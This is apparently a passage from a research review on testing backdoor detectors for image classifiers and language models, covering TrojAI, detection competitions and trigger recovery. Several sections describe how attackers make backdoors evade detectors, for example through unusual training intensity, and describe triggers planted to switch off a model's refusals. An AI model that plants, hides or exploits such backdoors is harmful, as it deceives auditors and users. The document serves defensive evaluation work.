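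To measure how well the detector detects unfamiliar backdoors, the team also has to hold back entire kinds of attack from its training, with their own triggers, payloads and training methods, and test it on those. Holding back a random tenth of the models isn't enough, because if 100 models have a red triangle as their trigger, a detector trained on 90 of them will probably recognize the other ten.

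Finally, the team should choose the threshold using clean models alone, for example so that 1% of them cause a false alarm, before it looks at any backdoored test model. AUROC is no substitute for testing at a fixed threshold. A detector that scores 5% of clean models above every backdoored model, and the other 95% below, has an AUROC of 0.95 but catches nothing at a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms. By the rule of three, the team also needs to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.

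### TrojAI

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes 19,264 models that the program's testers trained, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks for security tasks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

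In each round, research teams developed detectors using models labeled as clean or backdoored. They submitted the detectors to NIST, the US standards agency, which ran them on isolated computers against models the teams never saw. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so it might gradually have tuned its detector to the test models. To check for this, the testers ran detectors from one image round on a further holdout set. The detectors often scored higher on the training models than on the test models, but their test and holdout scores were about the same, so the teams had not learned much from repeated submissions.

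Trigger inversion was the most successful approach. In 15 of the 17 rounds where it worked acceptably, the best detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.90. Results varied widely between teams using the same general approach. In one image round, three teams' trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Methods that examined only the weights were faster but did worse as models got larger.

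In a 2024 round on large language models, four detectors scored a perfect 1.00, but the round had only 12 test models, so the scores are weak evidence of reliability. If six of the models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 39%. BAIT, one of the four, did much less well in Microsoft's later tests.

False alarms were a problem throughout the program. Some clean classifiers made many mistakes, and others had learned shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans. TrojAI's scoring counted flagging such a model as an error because nobody had tampered with it. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model misbehaves might find the alarm useful, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut, and a photograph of a cow on a beach might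 fool the model even without an attacker.

### Hiding backdoors from known detectors

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between attackers and detectors. For the main task, the organizers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The trigger was either a small patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole image. To make the backdoors harder to find, they started from clean networks and penalized the backdoored versions for differing too much from clean ones. Participants could develop their detectors on a labeled third of the networks.

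In two other tasks, participants knew that the networks had backdoors. They had to name the class that the trigger produced in one and locate the patch in the other.

| Task | Best entry | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the backdoor (AUROC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Naming the target class (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locating the patch (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The overlap is the area that the predicted and real patches share, divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size that share 44% of their area score about 28%. So the best entries nearly always detected a backdoor and identified the class it led to, but they located the trigger only roughly. A detector can evidently recognize the effects of backdoor training without finding the trigger.

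Other participants tried to plant backdoors that standard detectors would miss. The best of three standard detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.49, no better than guessing, on the winning attack. The organizers then used one of the top three attacks to train 1,000 new networks for a final round. Three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these networks, but two teams scored 1.00.

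This is encouraging for defenders, because later detectors may easily catch a backdoor that evades current ones. But an auditor can use only the detectors available when deciding whether to trust a model. The final round also used only small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

### Working inputs and planted triggers

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Participants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. An auditor who knows only D has neither the payloads nor any example triggers.

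The organizers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the participant's string. The other, called *recall*, measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. For each planted trigger y, it took the most similar submitted string x, then averaged over all the planted triggers:

recall = average over y of max over x of BLEU(x, y),

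where BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The winning team almost always made the model produce the payloads, scoring 0.987, but its recall for the planted triggers was only 0.167. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would give a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance, so the team had learned practically nothing about the planted triggers.

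Many strings can produce the same payload, and the planted ones weren't the most effective. In the models participants practiced on, a search that started from a planted trigger easily found a more effective string. The organizers tried to fix this in the final models, but the search could still often improve on the planted triggers, though more slowly.

A string that makes a model write malicious commands shows that the model can write them, but not that somebody planted a backdoor, because a good enough search can find strings that make clean models misbehave too. To show that a backdoor was planted, the auditor could run the same search on comparable clean models and see whether finding such a string takes more effort. Even if there is a backdoor, a filter that blocks the string the auditor found won't stop the attacker's real trigger if the two differ.

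*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest on models that write code. Like the earlier contest, it scored working strings and recovered triggers separately and gave participants the payloads.

Participants came much closer to the planted triggers in another competition, which Rando, Croce and colleagues organized and described in *Competition Report* (2024). The organizers trained five versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, each with a secret string that turned the refusals off. Twelve entrants submitted a string for each model, and an automatic grader gave lower scores to more harmful answers. The five models' scores totaled 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

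The runner-up recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger, the winner's string brought out more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, though the two shared no tokens.

The top two entries depended on having all five models. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which training can change. All five models came from the same base. A quarter of the examples used to teach each one to refuse contained its trigger, so the embeddings of the trigger's tokens should have moved unusually far. The winner kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed strongly from those in all four other models. For four of the five models, this reduced 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 62 tokens, there are fewer than a billion five-token strings to search.

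Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several such siblings of the suspect model. Participants also knew that every model had a backdoor, so the competition tested how well they could recover triggers, not whether they would have recognized a model without a backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street has set a similar challenge with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant named zxsimon reports that a wide variety of automated prompts found nothing interesting. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that prompting failed there too, but that white-box methods solved some of the models.

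### Stronger and weaker backdoors

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by changing a few ordinary training settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors planted at three levels of training intensity in a small language model that classified text. The learning rate in the table controls the size of each training step.

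| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Moderate training resembles the usual benchmark settings. Yan and colleagues compared it with conservative and aggressive training on two text datasets, using three kinds of trigger and three detectors, for a total of 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

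Aggressive and conservative training make triggers hard to detect for different reasons. Two of the detectors use gradient descent to search for the trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so the search gets no signal from similar strings. After conservative training, the search has a gradient to follow, but the trigger has a weaker effect, so the detector may not recognize it even if the search finds it.

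The third detector learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics about their weights, such as the average and the largest weight in each layer. Yan and colleagues trained it on models made with the usual settings. Aggressive training changed the weights so much that the resulting models looked unlike any backdoored model in the detector's training data. Adding such models to that data might help, but an attacker could then choose other settings.

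The tests used only one model, which was tiny by current standards. TrojAI's testers found a related weakness in larger models. Their 2024 language-model round had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors typically lowered a detector's AUROC by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor doesn't always evade detection.

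A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If the attacker can use the trigger 1,000 times, a backdoor that works one time in five will work about 200 times.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

TrojAI's testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors got better at handling other rounds' models as the program went on. Adapting detectors from images to text took much more work, even when the general approach stayed the same.

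Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, try to detect backdoors without depending on known attacks. Their scanner for image classifiers, TRODO, starts with pictures that don't belong to any of the classifier's classes, such as heavily distorted photographs. It changes each picture slightly to make the classifier more confident in whatever answer it gives. The idea is that training on a trigger creates "blind spots", where the classifier is wrongly confident about such pictures, so a backdoored classifier's confidence should rise more than a clean one's.

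A classifier with ten classes should have a confidence of about 0.1 on a meaningless picture. TRODO uses a clean reference classifier to measure how much the picture must change to raise this to 0.5, then allows a change of the same size when testing the suspect classifier. If the suspect's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.8, that is a rise of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the clean classifier. TRODO also uses the clean classifier to set how large a rise triggers an alarm.

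TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly when it had a few clean pictures from D to distort, and 79.4% when it used unrelated pictures. The tests covered eight kinds of attack as well as TrojAI models. The scanner needs no example of a trigger and doesn't learn from backdoored models, so its results are better evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks than those of a detector trained on the same kind of attack it is tested on. An auditor who knows only D could use something close to it. However, it works only on models that choose from a fixed list of classes.

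In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue that many different backdoors in language models rely on the same internal features. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean Qwen model and a backdoored version, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that changed most. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on four other backdoors, including one that made the model refuse harmless requests.

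Suppressing one of these features completely disabled the refusal backdoor, and suppressing another made a backdoor that misclassified the sentiment of reviews 96% less successful. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize triggered prompts, using features from a single backdoor that turned off refusals. They report that it also recognized triggered prompts for other backdoors, and did so better than methods based on raw activations or weight differences.

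An auditor without an example of the unknown backdoor might still be able to use this by planting other backdoors in copies of the base model and learning from those. This assumes that the unknown backdoor works in much the same way, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. When they planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, suppressing the feature that had worked so well before reduced the backdoor's success by only 42%, so the attacker's method affects how well the features transfer. The classifier also works only at the input level.

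### Advantages that a real audit may lack

Some of the best scores depend on how the researchers made the models. TrojAI's testers trained models from different random starting weights whenever they could, because fine-tuned copies of one model have such similar weights that the changes from a backdoor stand out. They couldn't afford to do this for large language models. Every language-model round used fine-tuned copies, so those rounds were probably easier than auditing a commercial model after extensive post-training.

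Knowing the form of the trigger can help just as much. In the task of locating patches, participants knew that every trigger was a rectangle. A month before the deadline, the organizers of Rando and colleagues' competition announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The runner-up had found the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" in one model, and used the hint to guess "GlobalWarmingIsReal". An attacker wouldn't offer such a hint, and some triggers aren't strings at all. One of Yan and colleagues' triggers was an uncommon sentence structure, which can contain any words.

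Planted behavior is also often more all-or-nothing than misbehavior that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually want a backdoor that works nearly every time with the trigger and never without it, and TrojAI's testers left out models whose backdoors weren't reliable enough. A model that learned in ordinary training to agree with its users may do so a little more when they sound confident and a little less when they ask for criticism, with no clear trigger for a detector to find. Even among planted behaviors, detection can depend on how the researchers trained the models, as it did for functional attribution on BackdoorBench and for the tools in *AuditBench*.

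Trigger detectors will probably do worse on misbehavior that nobody planted, but there is no good estimate of how much worse.

### What an alarm and a clean result mean

Suppose one in 100 of the models that an auditor receives has a backdoor. A detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and flags 5% of the clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

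For a model that the detector clears, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11%.

The alarm is probably false, but it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to investigate. The clean result is reassuring because it makes a backdoor about nine times less likely than it was before the test.

Now suppose the backdoor is of an unfamiliar kind, and the detector catches only 20% of those. If one in 100 models has such a backdoor, the probability after a clean result is

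(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84%,

so the auditor has learned very little. The detector's output is the same in both cases, and the auditor can't tell which calculation applies without knowing what kind of backdoor to expect. If the two kinds are equally common, the detector catches 55% of backdoors on average, and a clean result leaves a probability of about 0.48%.

Running the same detector again won't help much, because it will probably miss the same backdoor. A different detector can help if it tends to miss different backdoors. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from several teams worked better on the test models than combining detectors from one team, but the benefit was less consistent on the holdout models.

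The evaluation group METR faced a similar problem in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Finding nothing with a method that might miss the problem can't lower the problem's probability very much, so METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities.
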